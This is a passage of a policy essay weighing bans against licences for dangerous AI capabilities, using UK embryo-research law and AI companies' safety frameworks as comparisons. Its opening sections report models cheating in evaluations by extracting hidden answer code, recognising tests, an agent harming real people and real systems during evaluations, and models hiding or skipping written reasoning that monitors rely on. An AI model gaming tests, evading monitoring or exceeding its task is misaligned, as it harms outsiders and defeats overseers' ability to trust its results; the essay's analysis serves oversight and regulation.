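Some models cheat in evaluations. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability therefore depended heavily on how it scored these attempts. Evaluators who count a cheat as a success may credit the model with a skill it lacks, while those who count it as a failure may miss a skill the model had but didn't use.

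Another limit of METR's report is that METR had signed a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this, and its findings were not flattering, but a licensing authority would need evaluators who could publish a bad result without the developer's approval.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. During a July 2026 AISI evaluation, an AI agent went outside its task and took harmful action against real people. AISI later replayed the scenario with other models, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less but more often stated that they were being tested. The replay can't show whether these models behave better or are only better at recognising an evaluation.

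Evaluators have partly dealt with this by reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. If a model writes that it is avoiding an attack because someone is watching, evaluators know to distrust the result. This is one part of what AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls monitorability, the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

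In December 2026, AISI reported that this source of evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked several of the properties that make models monitorable and found many of them weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One property is how much a model needs to write down, because evaluators learn less from a model's writing when it can work out more without it. Without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best result from earlier models was on problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

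Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this without instructions. Even so, this ability alone is a problem for a safety case, because the developer can no longer argue that bad intentions would have shown up in the written reasoning.

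Tests can be dangerous. AISI gave its agents internet access during cyber tests because a real attacker would have it, and a few agents used it against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of the work about two months after reporting the incident. Zero Energy ran without internet access. This restriction protects outsiders, but the results may understate what a model could do with internet access, and a more artificial test is probably easier for a model to recognise as a test.

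### What AI testers could borrow from the embryo panels

The HFEA's expert panel could specify the experiments it needed and wait years for the results. Clinics then treated only a few patients, and doctors could monitor the patients' children. AI testers could use parts of this approach.

They could name their experiments in advance. An authority might require a developer to show that outside testers with a month and full access can't get the safeguarded model to carry out an attack on a range like Zero Energy. No published result for Astra has tested its safeguards as clearly under the conditions that matter. However, the authority would have to keep the details of the range secret, because a model could learn the answers. OpenAI had to replace ExploitBench because it feared Astra had already done so. The embryo panel didn't have this problem and could publish its whole list.

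AI evaluators even have an advantage in the number of trials they can run. The panel's concern about reversion was based on 31 stem cell lines, and every experiment used up donated eggs. Evaluators can copy a model exactly, run it thousands of times and change one detail of a scenario to see what difference it makes. Twelve runs of Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000. But evaluators learn little more from a thousand runs of an unrealistic test than from ten, and a model that recognises the test will do so in every run.

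The panel's long wait is harder to copy. The panel had almost six years, while AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. A law could easily extend four days to two months, which would be long enough for a serious attack on the safeguards, but a wait of several years wouldn't be useful. Pronuclear transfer changed little between 2011 and 2016, so evidence about it accumulated. Evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed Zero Energy, would have been misleading about the model that replaced it two months later.

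Staged release is the equivalent of following a few patients. A developer can start with a few hundred users, record what the model does and widen access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did something like this for Astra's advanced cyber abilities, though it gave the general public the restricted version at the same time.

A small trial of an AI model leaves out the people its safeguards are meant to stop. The first women to have mitochondrial donation were those at greatest risk of passing on disease, so their babies were a demanding test of the treatment. The first users of a powerful model, by contrast, are approved security professionals, who are among the people least likely to misuse it. A first month without incidents is decent evidence that the model behaves well in ordinary work, but almost none that its safeguards will stop a criminal. An authority can't give the model to real attackers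 to see what happens, so it would have to keep relying on testers who imitate them.

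## When a ban does better than a licence

An authority that relies on imperfect tests will license some dangerous AI models and refuse some harmless ones. A perfectly enforced ban stops every dangerous model, but also every harmless one. The better choice depends on how often each mistake happens and how serious it is. A small calculation can make this clearer, though its numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

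### The calculation

Suppose developers want to release AI models with a certain new capability. Each case is unsafe with probability *p*. Permitting a safe case brings a benefit *B*, and permitting an unsafe one causes a loss *L*. A review costs *C*, wrongly refuses safe cases at rate *a* and wrongly passes unsafe ones at rate *b*. A perfect ban is worth 0, since it brings neither benefit nor loss. The alternatives are worth, per case:

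- free permission: (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*
- a licence: (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*B* − *pbL* − *C*

Suppose *p* = 0.1, *B* = 10, *L* = 1,000, *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.05 and *C* = 1, so that out of 1,000 cases, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. Free permission gains 9,000 from the safe cases and loses 100,000 from the unsafe ones, for a net loss of 91 per case. A licensing authority approves 720 of the safe cases and 5 of the unsafe ones. It gains 7,200, loses 5,000 and spends 1,000 on reviews, for a net gain of 1.2 per case.

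The licence does slightly better than the ban. The reviewers miss only 5% of the unsafe cases, but each miss cancels the benefit of 100 correct approvals. If they missed more than 6.2%, the ban would be better. A real authority would find it hard to tell whether its reviewers were above or below that rate. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 6.2%, it would have to give them about 48 models already known to be unsafe and see them catch every one. If the loss from each miss were ten times larger, they could miss no more than 0.62%, and the authority would need about 480 such models.

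False refusals matter less here than false passes. Eliminating false refusals would raise the licence's value from 1.2 to 3, while eliminating false passes would raise it to 6.2.

With the other numbers unchanged, licensing is the best of the three methods when between about 0.3% and 12% of cases are unsafe. Below that range, leaving the capability alone is better because the burden of reviews outweighs the harm they prevent. Above it, a ban is better because licensing lets too many unsafe cases through. People who disagree about whether to ban a capability, license it or leave it alone may therefore differ only on how likely it is to be unsafe.

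### Repeated applications

A developer may apply again after the authority refuses it. Suppose each developer can try up to five times, the reviewers' errors are independent across attempts, and the total cost of review stays the same. An unsafe case then has a 22.6% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95^5). Nearly every safe case also passes, but the licence's value still falls to about −14.6.

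Even a second attempt makes the licence worse than the ban. It adds about 1.4 in benefits from safe cases and 4.8 in losses from unsafe ones, so the licence's value drops to −2.1. For the licence to match the ban after five attempts, reviewers would have to wrongly pass no more than about 1.6% of unsafe cases at each review.

Assuming independent errors is pessimistic for a single developer, because a test that reliably detects a certain flaw will detect it again next time. Errors are closer to independent when each application gets new reviewers, or when the developer can change the model just enough to alter the results. They may also be fairly independent across companies. If ten companies each submitted an unsafe model, a ban would reject all ten on the same grounds, while licensing would have a 40% chance of approving at least one, which could be enough for a disaster.

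An authority can reduce the problem of repeat applications by telling reviewers about earlier refusals, charging for every review and refusing to reconsider a case without new evidence. It can't stop them altogether without shutting out developers that return with better evidence.

### A ban that leaks

Real bans are imperfect because they usually rest on a proxy, such as training compute, which has already proved unreliable. If the proxy misses a tenth of all cases, safe and unsafe alike, developers can release those models without review, and the ban is worth a tenth of −91, or −9.1. A licence that covered every case would do better than this ban even if reviewers wrongly passed 15% of the unsafe models.

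That comparison is unfair if the authority uses the same proxy to decide who must apply for a licence, because the same tenth of cases would then escape licensing too.

| Arrangement | Value per case |
|---|---|
| Free permission | −91 |
| Perfect ban | 0 |
| Licence, one application | +1.2 |
| Licence, up to five applications | −14.6 |
| Ban whose proxy misses a tenth of cases | −9.1 |
| Licence whose proxy misses a tenth of cases | −8.0 |

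A bad proxy therefore damages bans and licensing about equally. It favours licensing only if the authority can reach cases that the wording of a ban would miss, for example through a power to call in any model that worries its testers. A criminal ban can't easily include such a power, because people have to be able to find out in advance what the law forbids.

### When to settle what the law forbids

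The calculation includes the cost of reviews but no cost for a ban. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of two kinds of law. Lawmakers decide in advance what a rule, such as a speed limit, requires. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides after the driver has acted what the law required. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily work out what it requires of them.

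A licence falls between a rule and a standard, because the authority decides what is allowed after the legislature has passed the law but before the applicant acts. A developer gets an answer before release, which it couldn't get from a court judging its conduct afterwards, but somebody has to pay for a review in every case. Lawmakers pay to draft a ban only once. If drafting a good ban cost as much as 200 reviews, the ban would be cheaper after 200 cases. A drink-driving limit applies to millions of journeys, so it is worth the cost of careful drafting. Frontier AI has few developers and each new model differs from the last, which makes individual review more attractive on cost alone.

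A ban can also draw fine distinctions. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how finely a law distinguishes between cases from when somebody settles those distinctions. A legislature could forbid AI models from giving detailed help with listed viruses without restricting the rest of virology. A more detailed ban would cause fewer false refusals, but lawmakers would have to know more before writing it, and developers would have more boundaries to argue about.

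*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators begin with broad principles for frontier AI, watch closely how developers follow them, and probably move towards specific rules over time. The paper addresses how specific requirements should be, not whether to ban or license. But somebody has to judge whether a company has met a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", so the advice favours something like licensing at first.

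The recommendation depends on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, that regulators have limited expertise and information, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty. They accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules.

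The most doubtful assumption in the calculation is that *b* is low, which means that regulators with limited expertise can judge companies' practices well. To address this, the paper calls for close oversight and an urgent effort to build up regulators' capacity. If regulators don't gain that capacity, companies will decide for themselves what the principles mean.

A legislature that knows too little about an activity has good reason to postpone detailed rules, but not necessarily to let developers go ahead in the meantime. Forbidding the whole activity takes much less knowledge than separating its safe forms from its dangerous ones. A ban also gives up benefits, but that may be worth it if the possible harm is large enough.

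### Limits as commitments

A ban prevents officials from approving a model even when approval would be right. If the number of dangerous cases is fixed, as the calculation assumes, this can only do harm. But according to Indiana University's summary of his work, the economist Thomas Schelling showed that a party can strengthen its position by openly worsening its own options. A company that knows it can't get permission has little reason to spend a billion dollars on a forbidden model. Under licensing, it might spend the money and then argue that a refusal would waste it. A ban can therefore reduce the number of dangerous cases that arise.

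Schelling (1980) concluded in *The Strategy of Conflict* that unspoken agreements need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. He considered how enemies limit a war without formal negotiation. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies didn't use poison gas against each other's armies. Each side could recognise "no gas" as a limit, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and under what circumstances. Similarly, a negotiator who retreats from demanding 60% to 50% can plausibly stop there, but one who retreats to 49% will look ready to keep retreating.

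A limit can hold even when it marks only a difference of degree, as the 14-day limit on embryo research does. Schelling found that precedents and round numbers attract agreement, because anyone who rejects them has to answer the question "If not here, where?" Two weeks was a round figure with precedents in American and British guidelines. A training limit of 10^24 operations is less distinctive, because 10^23 and 10^25 are just as round and the EU already uses 10^25 for another purpose. A ban on letting AI command nuclear weapons would be easier to hold, because giving an AI system even a little command would breach it.

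Keeping a commitment can mean refusing some uses that clearly should be allowed. *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling's 2005 Nobel Prize lecture, describes how nuclear weapons went unused for six decades after 1945. By the end of the Eisenhower administration, the smallest nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so the line between the two no longer matched their destructive power. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, called the line a "false distinction" and wanted to get rid of it. A 1970s proposal would have generated clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms controllers and energy analysts rejected it unanimously and, as far as Schelling could tell, without argument. They thought that even useful nuclear explosions would weaken the taboo on all the rest.

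Approving a harmless case may make the next dangerous one harder to refuse, and officials who assess each case separately will overlook that harm. Schelling warned that an official who dislikes an all-or-none limit may try to break it when little is at stake, so that it no longer constrains them when the stakes are high. Licensing creates many more such opportunities because officials routinely approve easy cases.

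The nuclear history is still a single case, and Schelling acknowledged that it might have been good luck. A state considering a nuclear attack also has to fear nuclear retaliation. A company that breaks a limit on AI may face only a fine, so an AI ban would need strong enforcement to have a similar deterrent effect.

### Applicants who choose when to stop testing

So far we have treated the rate of false passes as a fixed property of the reviewers. In practice it also depends on the applicant, who usually pays for the research and decides when there is enough. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that gains from approval whether or not its product is good, and a regulator that gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Research gradually raises or lowers the regulator's belief that the product is good, and the regulator's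 decision is final.

If the company can apply only once, and the regulator must decide on the evidence it receives, the company stops its research as soon as approval becomes barely worthwhile for the regulator. With *B* = 10 and *L* = 1,000, that happens when the regulator is about 99% sure that the capability is safe. At that point, the expected benefit (0.99 × 10) and the expected loss (0.01 × 1,000) roughly cancel out. If research costs nothing, every safe case passes and so do 9% of the unsafe ones. The public gains nothing compared with a ban, and the cost of the review brings the licence's value down to −1.

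A regulator that can ask for more research will set a higher standard. But the company pays for that research, so it gives up sooner when early results are poor, and abandons some good products. Henry and Ottaviani found that both sides do better if the regulator commits to a standard before the research starts. The best standard to commit to is more lenient than the one the regulator would otherwise insist on, because a company that faces an easier, fixed target will persist longer. But this commitment is hard to keep, because once the research is going well, the regulator will want to ask for more.

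American drug law developed roughly as follows. A 1906 law punished companies for mislabelling or adulterating medicines. After the drug Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 106 people, a 1938 law required safety data before sale, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, amendments in 1962 led to a system in which the FDA could commit to a standard before research began.

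In Henry and Ottaviani's model, stronger regulators don't always produce better results. When research is cheap and delay does little harm, a regulator that commits to a standard comes close to the ideal, while company control leads to too many false passes. When research is expensive or delay does serious harm, company control can do better, because a regulator that ignores the company's costs demands too much research. AI tests are cheap compared with clinical trials, which favours a standard set in advance. Developers could reply that delay does serious harm in such a fast-moving field, which in the model would count against a strict regulator.

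Their model also assumes that everyone sees the research. If the company kept its results private, the outcome would be the same only if it could prove what it had found and the regulator could see how long the research had lasted. An AI developer might run forty evaluations and submit the ten best. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which players who wanted an evaluator's approval always gained from being able to manipulate sample selection. An AI authority could make selective reporting harder by requiring developers to register each evaluation before running it.

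### Losses that nobody can undo

The calculation also assumes that a false pass causes the whole loss. If an authority could switch off an unsafe model after a fifth of the damage, *L* would fall to 200 and the licence would be worth 5.2. The licence would then beat a ban even if reviewers wrongly passed 30% of unsafe cases. Early shutdown could be realistic for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but not for an open-weight model. Licensing one of those would require much better reviewers.

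The method works poorly for extreme losses such as human extinction. If *L* has no limit, any chance of a false pass outweighs every benefit, so the calculation favours a perfect ban even if the chance of disaster is one in a trillion. An argument for a ban therefore needs some evidence that the danger is likely enough to take seriously, as well as a description of how bad it would be.

Other industries tolerate small risks of disaster. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues think AI risk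 estimates are still too unreliable to decide cases. They would use the estimates to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds. The calculation here should be treated with the same caution. It can help lawmakers decide where to put a limit, but licensing a particular model because the result was +1.2 would be reckless.

### The value of waiting

Waiting is valuable because a regulator can usually correct a mistaken refusal later but may never be able to correct a mistaken approval. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a regulator that is free to wait doesn't approve as soon as the expected benefits of approval equal the expected harms. It would give up almost nothing by waiting a little longer at that point, and more evidence might prevent a serious mistake.

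Suppose a capability would be useful for ten years, so that waiting a year loses a tenth of the benefit, and that a year's research would cut false passes from 5% to 1%. Waiting and then licensing would be worth about 4.5 per case, compared with 1.2 for licensing immediately. Even if the research had only a one-in-five chance of achieving that cut, and otherwise achieved nothing, waiting would be slightly better. A temporary ban can therefore make sense for a capability that lawmakers expect to permit eventually.

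However, if a ban also stops the research that would show whether a technique is safe, people may know no more after another year. The 14-day limit stopped such research on reversion, whereas the law on gene editing banned use but let research continue.

Evidence about AI can also get worse over time, as AISI found with monitoring. If reviewers wrongly passed 6% of unsafe cases after a year instead of 5%, the delayed licence would be worth −0.5. Waiting for evidence is a good policy only if someone is improving the tests faster than models outgrow them.

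### Pressure on the decider

Reviewers may make more mistakes when an applicant has more to gain. A company with billions of dollars at stake can hire better lawyers, produce longer safety cases and complain to ministers about delay. In the illustrative case, the licence would become worse than the ban if this pressure raised the rate of false passes by only 1.2 percentage points. Outsiders might not notice the increase, because a careful authority and one that gives in to applicants can have equally low refusal rates, as the HFEA's record shows.

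Pressure can also make officials too cautious. The public can see the victims of a false pass, but it rarely knows who would have benefited from a refused product. An authority that refused every applicant to avoid blame would be worth −1 per case, since it would have the same results as a ban plus the cost of the reviews.

A published standard offers some protection against both kinds of pressure. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk threshold in advance can prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, but warn that it may encourage artificially low risk estimates. Pressure would then shift from the decision to the evidence, where independent evaluators are more likely to notice it. Under a ban, officials cannot grant permission, so a company has much less reason to pressure them.

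### Conditions that favour each method

A ban is better than a licence for a capability that has little legitimate use and could cause an enormous, permanent loss, especially if tests often miss the danger. A ban is also better when many applicants would keep trying to get a licence. But lawmakers must be able to define what they are forbidding clearly enough for a court to recognise a breach. Detailed help for anonymous users with growing a pandemic virus would be a strong candidate for a ban, because few people need it and an epidemic cannot be undone.

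A licence is better than a ban when most cases are safe and useful, the authority can stop a harmful one in time, and reviewers have reliable evidence chosen by someone other than the applicant. The ability to find software flaws may meet these conditions when a developer keeps the model on its own computers and offers access to vetted security teams, because defenders need the ability and the developer can cut off a user who abuses it. If the developer published the model's weights, it would lose that control, and the case for a ban would become much stronger.

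Lawmakers can often do better by banning a recognisable group of dangerous cases and licensing the rest, as British embryo law does. Suppose half the cases in a group of 100 are unsafe, and the other 900 cases include 50 more unsafe ones. Licensing all 1,000 is still worth 1.2 per case. But licensing the dangerous group is worth −22 per case, so banning that group and licensing the rest raises the overall average to 3.4. The gain comes entirely from identifying the dangerous group correctly. If lawmakers banned 100 cases at random, the average would fall to 1.1.

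## How limits and licences are changed under pressure

A ban can discourage a company from investing in a forbidden model only if the company expects the ban to last. That depends on who can change the ban, and on what those people do once obeying it requires a sacrifice. The 14-day limit began to constrain embryo research fairly recently. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics pointed out in June 2026 that laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, rather than because they can't keep them alive. Leading AI companies have faced similar pressure over their self-imposed commitments, and have loosened them much sooner.

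### The case for 28 days

In November 2024 the HFEA's board met to decide whether to recommend a longer limit. An HFEA staff paper (2024) described days 14 to 28 as a "black box". In that fortnight the heart forms as a simple tube and begins to pump, other organs start to develop, and a sheet of cells folds into the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Many of the faults that lead to miscarriage and birth defects also arise then. After day 28 researchers can use tissue from miscarriages and abortions, so a 28-day limit would close much of the gap in what they can observe.

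The paper also gave reasons for doubt. Nobody yet knows how faithfully a laboratory dish can imitate the womb at this stage, and researchers still have more to learn from days 7 to 14. They might also be able to use embryo models in place of some embryos. In 2023 a French advisory body opposed a longer limit for embryos because of proposals to allow research on models up to the equivalent of day 28. HFEA staff thought scientists would still have to check such models against real embryos of the same age. That is a good reason to let a few projects grow embryos for comparison, but a weaker reason to allow later research in general.

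The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) record a "clear majority" for recommending a change. Members agreed on a new limit of 28 days, and wanted it to be fixed for the sake of public confidence and clarity for researchers. They did not want every project to have the full 28 days. A researcher who needed to go past day 14 would have to name a specific stopping point, no later than the research required, and the HFEA would judge each case. The proposal would therefore move the bright line from 14 to 28 days and apply stricter licensing to research between the two.

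Some members of the public who discussed a 28-day limit liked it because it has a clear biological marker, the closing of the neural tube. Warnock's committee used the primitive streak to stop research at about the point where something its members cared about began. The new limit would instead come after the neural tube closes, because scientists want to watch that happen.

The availability of other tissue is a better argument for 28 days, but it is a practical one, and Warnock's committee distrusted practical cut-offs because circumstances change. It also doesn't apply to the placenta. According to the HFEA's paper, errors in the placenta between days 14 and 42 may cause pre-eclampsia, stillbirth and other serious complications, and researchers can't study how the placenta develops using tissue from abortions and miscarriages. A 28-day limit would still prevent researchers from studying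 embryos in the second half of that period, so anyone who later wants a 42-day limit could cite the HFEA's reasoning.

Some opponents feared that older embryos might feel pain. HFEA staff replied that even at 28 days an embryo has only the first forerunners of the cells that will form a nervous system, and that nobody can detect coordinated nerve impulses until about 20 weeks. This reassurance would apply equally to an embryo at 42 days.

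### What the public said

Public opinion looks very different depending on who asked and what they asked. *Plans to remove 14-day limit for experimenting on embryos rejected by 97%*, an article by the campaign group Right To Life UK, gives figures from a consultation that the HFEA held in 2023. Of the 4,563 members of the public who answered the relevant question, 4,429 were opposed. However, anyone could respond, and people with strong objections are the most likely to do so. The article's totals also imply that another 782 answers came from special interest groups and individuals, and that only 91 of these, about 12%, were opposed.

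The HFEA had asked whether future changes, which could include a longer limit, should be possible through secondary legislation. It hadn't asked directly about 28 days. Ministers draft secondary legislation under powers in an existing Act, and Parliament can normally accept or reject it but not amend it. Some respondents may have objected to this procedure, and others to any research on embryos.

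A 2022 Ipsos survey for the Progress Educational Trust found that 41% of people supported embryo research and 18% opposed it, while most of the rest had no view either way. This is better evidence about the whole population, but the figures are for embryo research in general and don't show how many people wanted a longer limit.

The most detailed evidence then available came from a public dialogue with 70 people from across the UK. A majority supported some extension if regulation stayed strict and the research could lead to real benefits, such as fewer miscarriages. The Human Developmental Biology Initiative's *HDBI public dialogue report* explains that the organisers wanted to hear people's hopes and concerns so that research would continue with society's consent. The initiative has an interest in embryo research, and 70 people is a small group. Still, the participants had time to learn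 about the subject and attach conditions to their answers, which a survey rarely allows. The consultation mainly shows that any government proposing a longer limit will face organised and committed opposition.

### The Nuffield Council recommends 30 days

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published the conclusions of its own review, which found an extension ethically justified. It recommended a maximum of 30 days, two more than the HFEA's, to give researchers more scope to study the closing of the neural tube and the first stages of organ formation. Like the HFEA, the Council wants anyone working past day 14 to justify a specific limit for their project, which the HFEA would approve, monitor and enforce as a licence condition.

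Two extra days make little moral difference, but the proposed maximum has grown before Parliament has voted on any extension. The biological marker evidently doesn't settle the number. In June the Council said its aim was "not to advocate for a particular outcome", but six months later it advocated one. The evidence may simply have persuaded its working group, which drew on a citizens' summit of about 110 people and conversations with groups that medical researchers often overlook.

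The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* includes criticism from Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo. Smajdor points out that the public has learned about the benefits of longer research from the scientists who want to do it and would gain most directly from permission, and thinks earlier promises of cures from embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated.

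Two scientists quoted alongside Smajdor, Norah Fogarty of King's College London and Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute, welcomed the report. Supporters can also point to improvements in IVF, which the HFEA credits partly to embryo research. Its paper shows that the pregnancy rate per embryo transferred for patients aged 18 to 34 rose from 11% in 1991 to 42% in 2022. But all of that improvement came under the 14-day limit, so it is stronger evidence for embryo research than for a longer limit.

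Smajdor also suggests that the 14-day limit may only ever have been a symbol of what the public would accept. But since 2016 it has stopped research that scientists could otherwise have tried.

### Why the limit is still 14 days

The HFEA can recommend a new limit but can't introduce one. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, said that Parliament must decide whether and how to modernise fertility law. The government left fertility law reform out of the King's Speech in May 2026, which set out its plans for new laws, and the HFEA's chair called this disappointing.

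Baroness Blake, answering for the government in the House of Lords on 4 June, accepted that the 1990 Act needed updating but said there was no time to reform it in the current session of Parliament and that the government was considering options for later (Hansard, 2026). Two years after the HFEA's recommendation, its licence committee still has to refuse any project that would run past day 14.

That separation also protects the public from a regulator that has become too keen on the work it regulates. Right To Life UK quotes a House of Commons committee's concern in 2005 that the HFEA had "crossed the boundary from regulation to advocacy". The HFEA knows the science well and should advise the government on it, but its enthusiasm would be more dangerous if it could act on its own advice.

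A proposal from the June debate could weaken this protection. Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, suggested that even a limited reform could allow a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation, to extend the 14-day limit. A minister could then propose a longer limit, and Parliament could approve it without debating a whole bill.

This procedure can still be open and democratic, as it was for the 2015 regulations on mitochondrial donation. But it would make every later extension easier, which matters more than whether the first one stops at day 28 or day 30. Right To Life UK's complaint that secondary legislation receives less scrutiny is reasonable, even if one rejects the group's view of embryos.

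### Promises AI companies made to themselves

An AI company can change its own safety framework without a legislature's permission. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous ones. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. Its board had to approve changes after consulting a trust that helps choose the board.

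In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, seemed likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. In October 2024 it added a milder exception. It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

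In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Few companies could reliably stop such theft, so Anthropic may have been more honest in promising less. However, an outside regulator would be expected to prevent a company from changing a standard just before having to meet it.

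Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic now separated the precautions it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. It might still delay a model, but chiefly if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also committed to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

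Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued that the least careful developers would then set the pace. It added that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a company couldn't achieve the strongest security without government help. Chris Painter, policy director at METR, feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

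Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would delay the technology only a little. But it had serious rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause would matter only when pausing would hurt the company. The promise lasted 29 months. If one company can't reasonably stop while others continue, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds them all, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since asked for legislation.

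OpenAI wrote a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer, to avoid a race to the bottom.

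The reasoning is sound when the rival's model is just as dangerous and easy to obtain, because a criminal whom OpenAI turned away could use that model instead. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions, and the conditions allow standards to fall a long way. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of harmful requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 80%. OpenAI could drop to 85% and still be more careful than the rival. A third company that blocks 95% could then cite OpenAI as a reason to loosen its own safeguards.

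Companies sometimes accept delays to comply with voluntary frameworks, as when OpenAI briefly paused some of its work on Astra. A delay long enough for a competitor to overtake OpenAI would be a harder test of its framework.

The 14-day limit has lasted much better than these promises, but it has also been under less pressure. An embryologist who has to stop an experiment may lose an important discovery, whereas an AI company that stops training may lose billions of dollars and its place in the market. A law that bound all AI companies would remove the fear of being overtaken by a domestic rival, but companies would still have a financial reason to oppose the limit and would spend money trying to change the law.

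### The slippery slope

Opponents of the 1990 Act feared that each permission would lead to a larger one, and the law did become more permissive. Parliament widened the permitted purposes of research in 2001, repealed one of the original prohibitions through the 2008 Act and legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015. But these changes were not a slippery slope in the sense of carrying people further than they would have chosen to go, because Members of Parliament chose each step openly and could have refused it.

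Embryo testing is a harder case, because the HFEA itself decides how much to allow. A clinic takes a few cells from an IVF embryo and tests them for an inherited disease, so that the patient can have an unaffected embryo implanted. The law permits this only if someone with the abnormality would face a significant risk of a serious disability, illness or other medical condition. The HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee decides which conditions qualify. The HFEA's list had more than 1,900 conditions in September 2025 and more than 2,000 by May 2026. Applications rose from 45 to 84 in the year to March 2026.

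Those numbers could mean that the committee has become more lenient, or that it has applied the same standard to many more diseases. Frances Flinter, who chairs it, told the board that clinics used to test only for the more common genetic disorders, such as Huntington's disease and cystic fibrosis, but that advances in genetics now make it possible to diagnose more complex ones. More people also have tests before treatment to find out whether they carry a disease. Her explanation is plausible, since there are thousands of rare genetic diseases, many of them severe.

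Researchers could test this by asking experts to rate the seriousness of randomly sampled conditions, some approved early and some late, without telling them the dates. If the later conditions were clearly milder, each approval probably served as a precedent for a slightly weaker case.

The HFEA reviews its list of licensed conditions every five or six years, mainly to see whether better treatment has made a condition less serious. It has told clinics that its committee can retain, amend or remove conditions. Expert reviewers are now checking whether all 2,000 or so still meet the legal test, and are expected to report to the board in autumn 2026. The HFEA (2026) also plans to review chromosomal disorders, which it effectively licenses as a single group. Group licences deserve particular attention because clinics can start testing for milder disorders within the group without anyone deciding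 that those disorders are serious enough.

If the reviewers recommend removing even a few conditions and the committee agrees, that would be good evidence that licensing can narrow as well as widen. If they remove none, the result will be harder to interpret, because every condition may still qualify, or nobody may want to tell families that a test they were counting on is no longer available.

Tissue matching is a better example of a slippery slope. In 2001 the HFEA decided to allow clinics to test an embryo for compatibility with a sick brother or sister, so that the baby could later provide cells for treatment. The 1990 Act didn't mention this purpose. Josephine Quintavalle, the campaigner who later criticised the Newcastle licence, challenged the decision in court, and the House of Lords ruled in 2005 that the HFEA had the power to permit such testing. Parliament wrote it into the Act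 only in 2008, seven years after the regulator had allowed it. The practice has not become routine, because the committee still has to approve each patient.

The law has completely stopped another extension, polygenic testing, which combines the effects of many genes to estimate an embryo's chance of developing common diseases. In Progress Educational Trust's *Why PGT-P is not lawful in the UK*, the regulator explains that clinics may not perform this test or use its results to choose an embryo. Parliament listed the purposes for which clinics may test embryos, and polygenic testing falls outside them. The committee has no power to approve it, so its 2,000 earlier approvals don't help an applicant.

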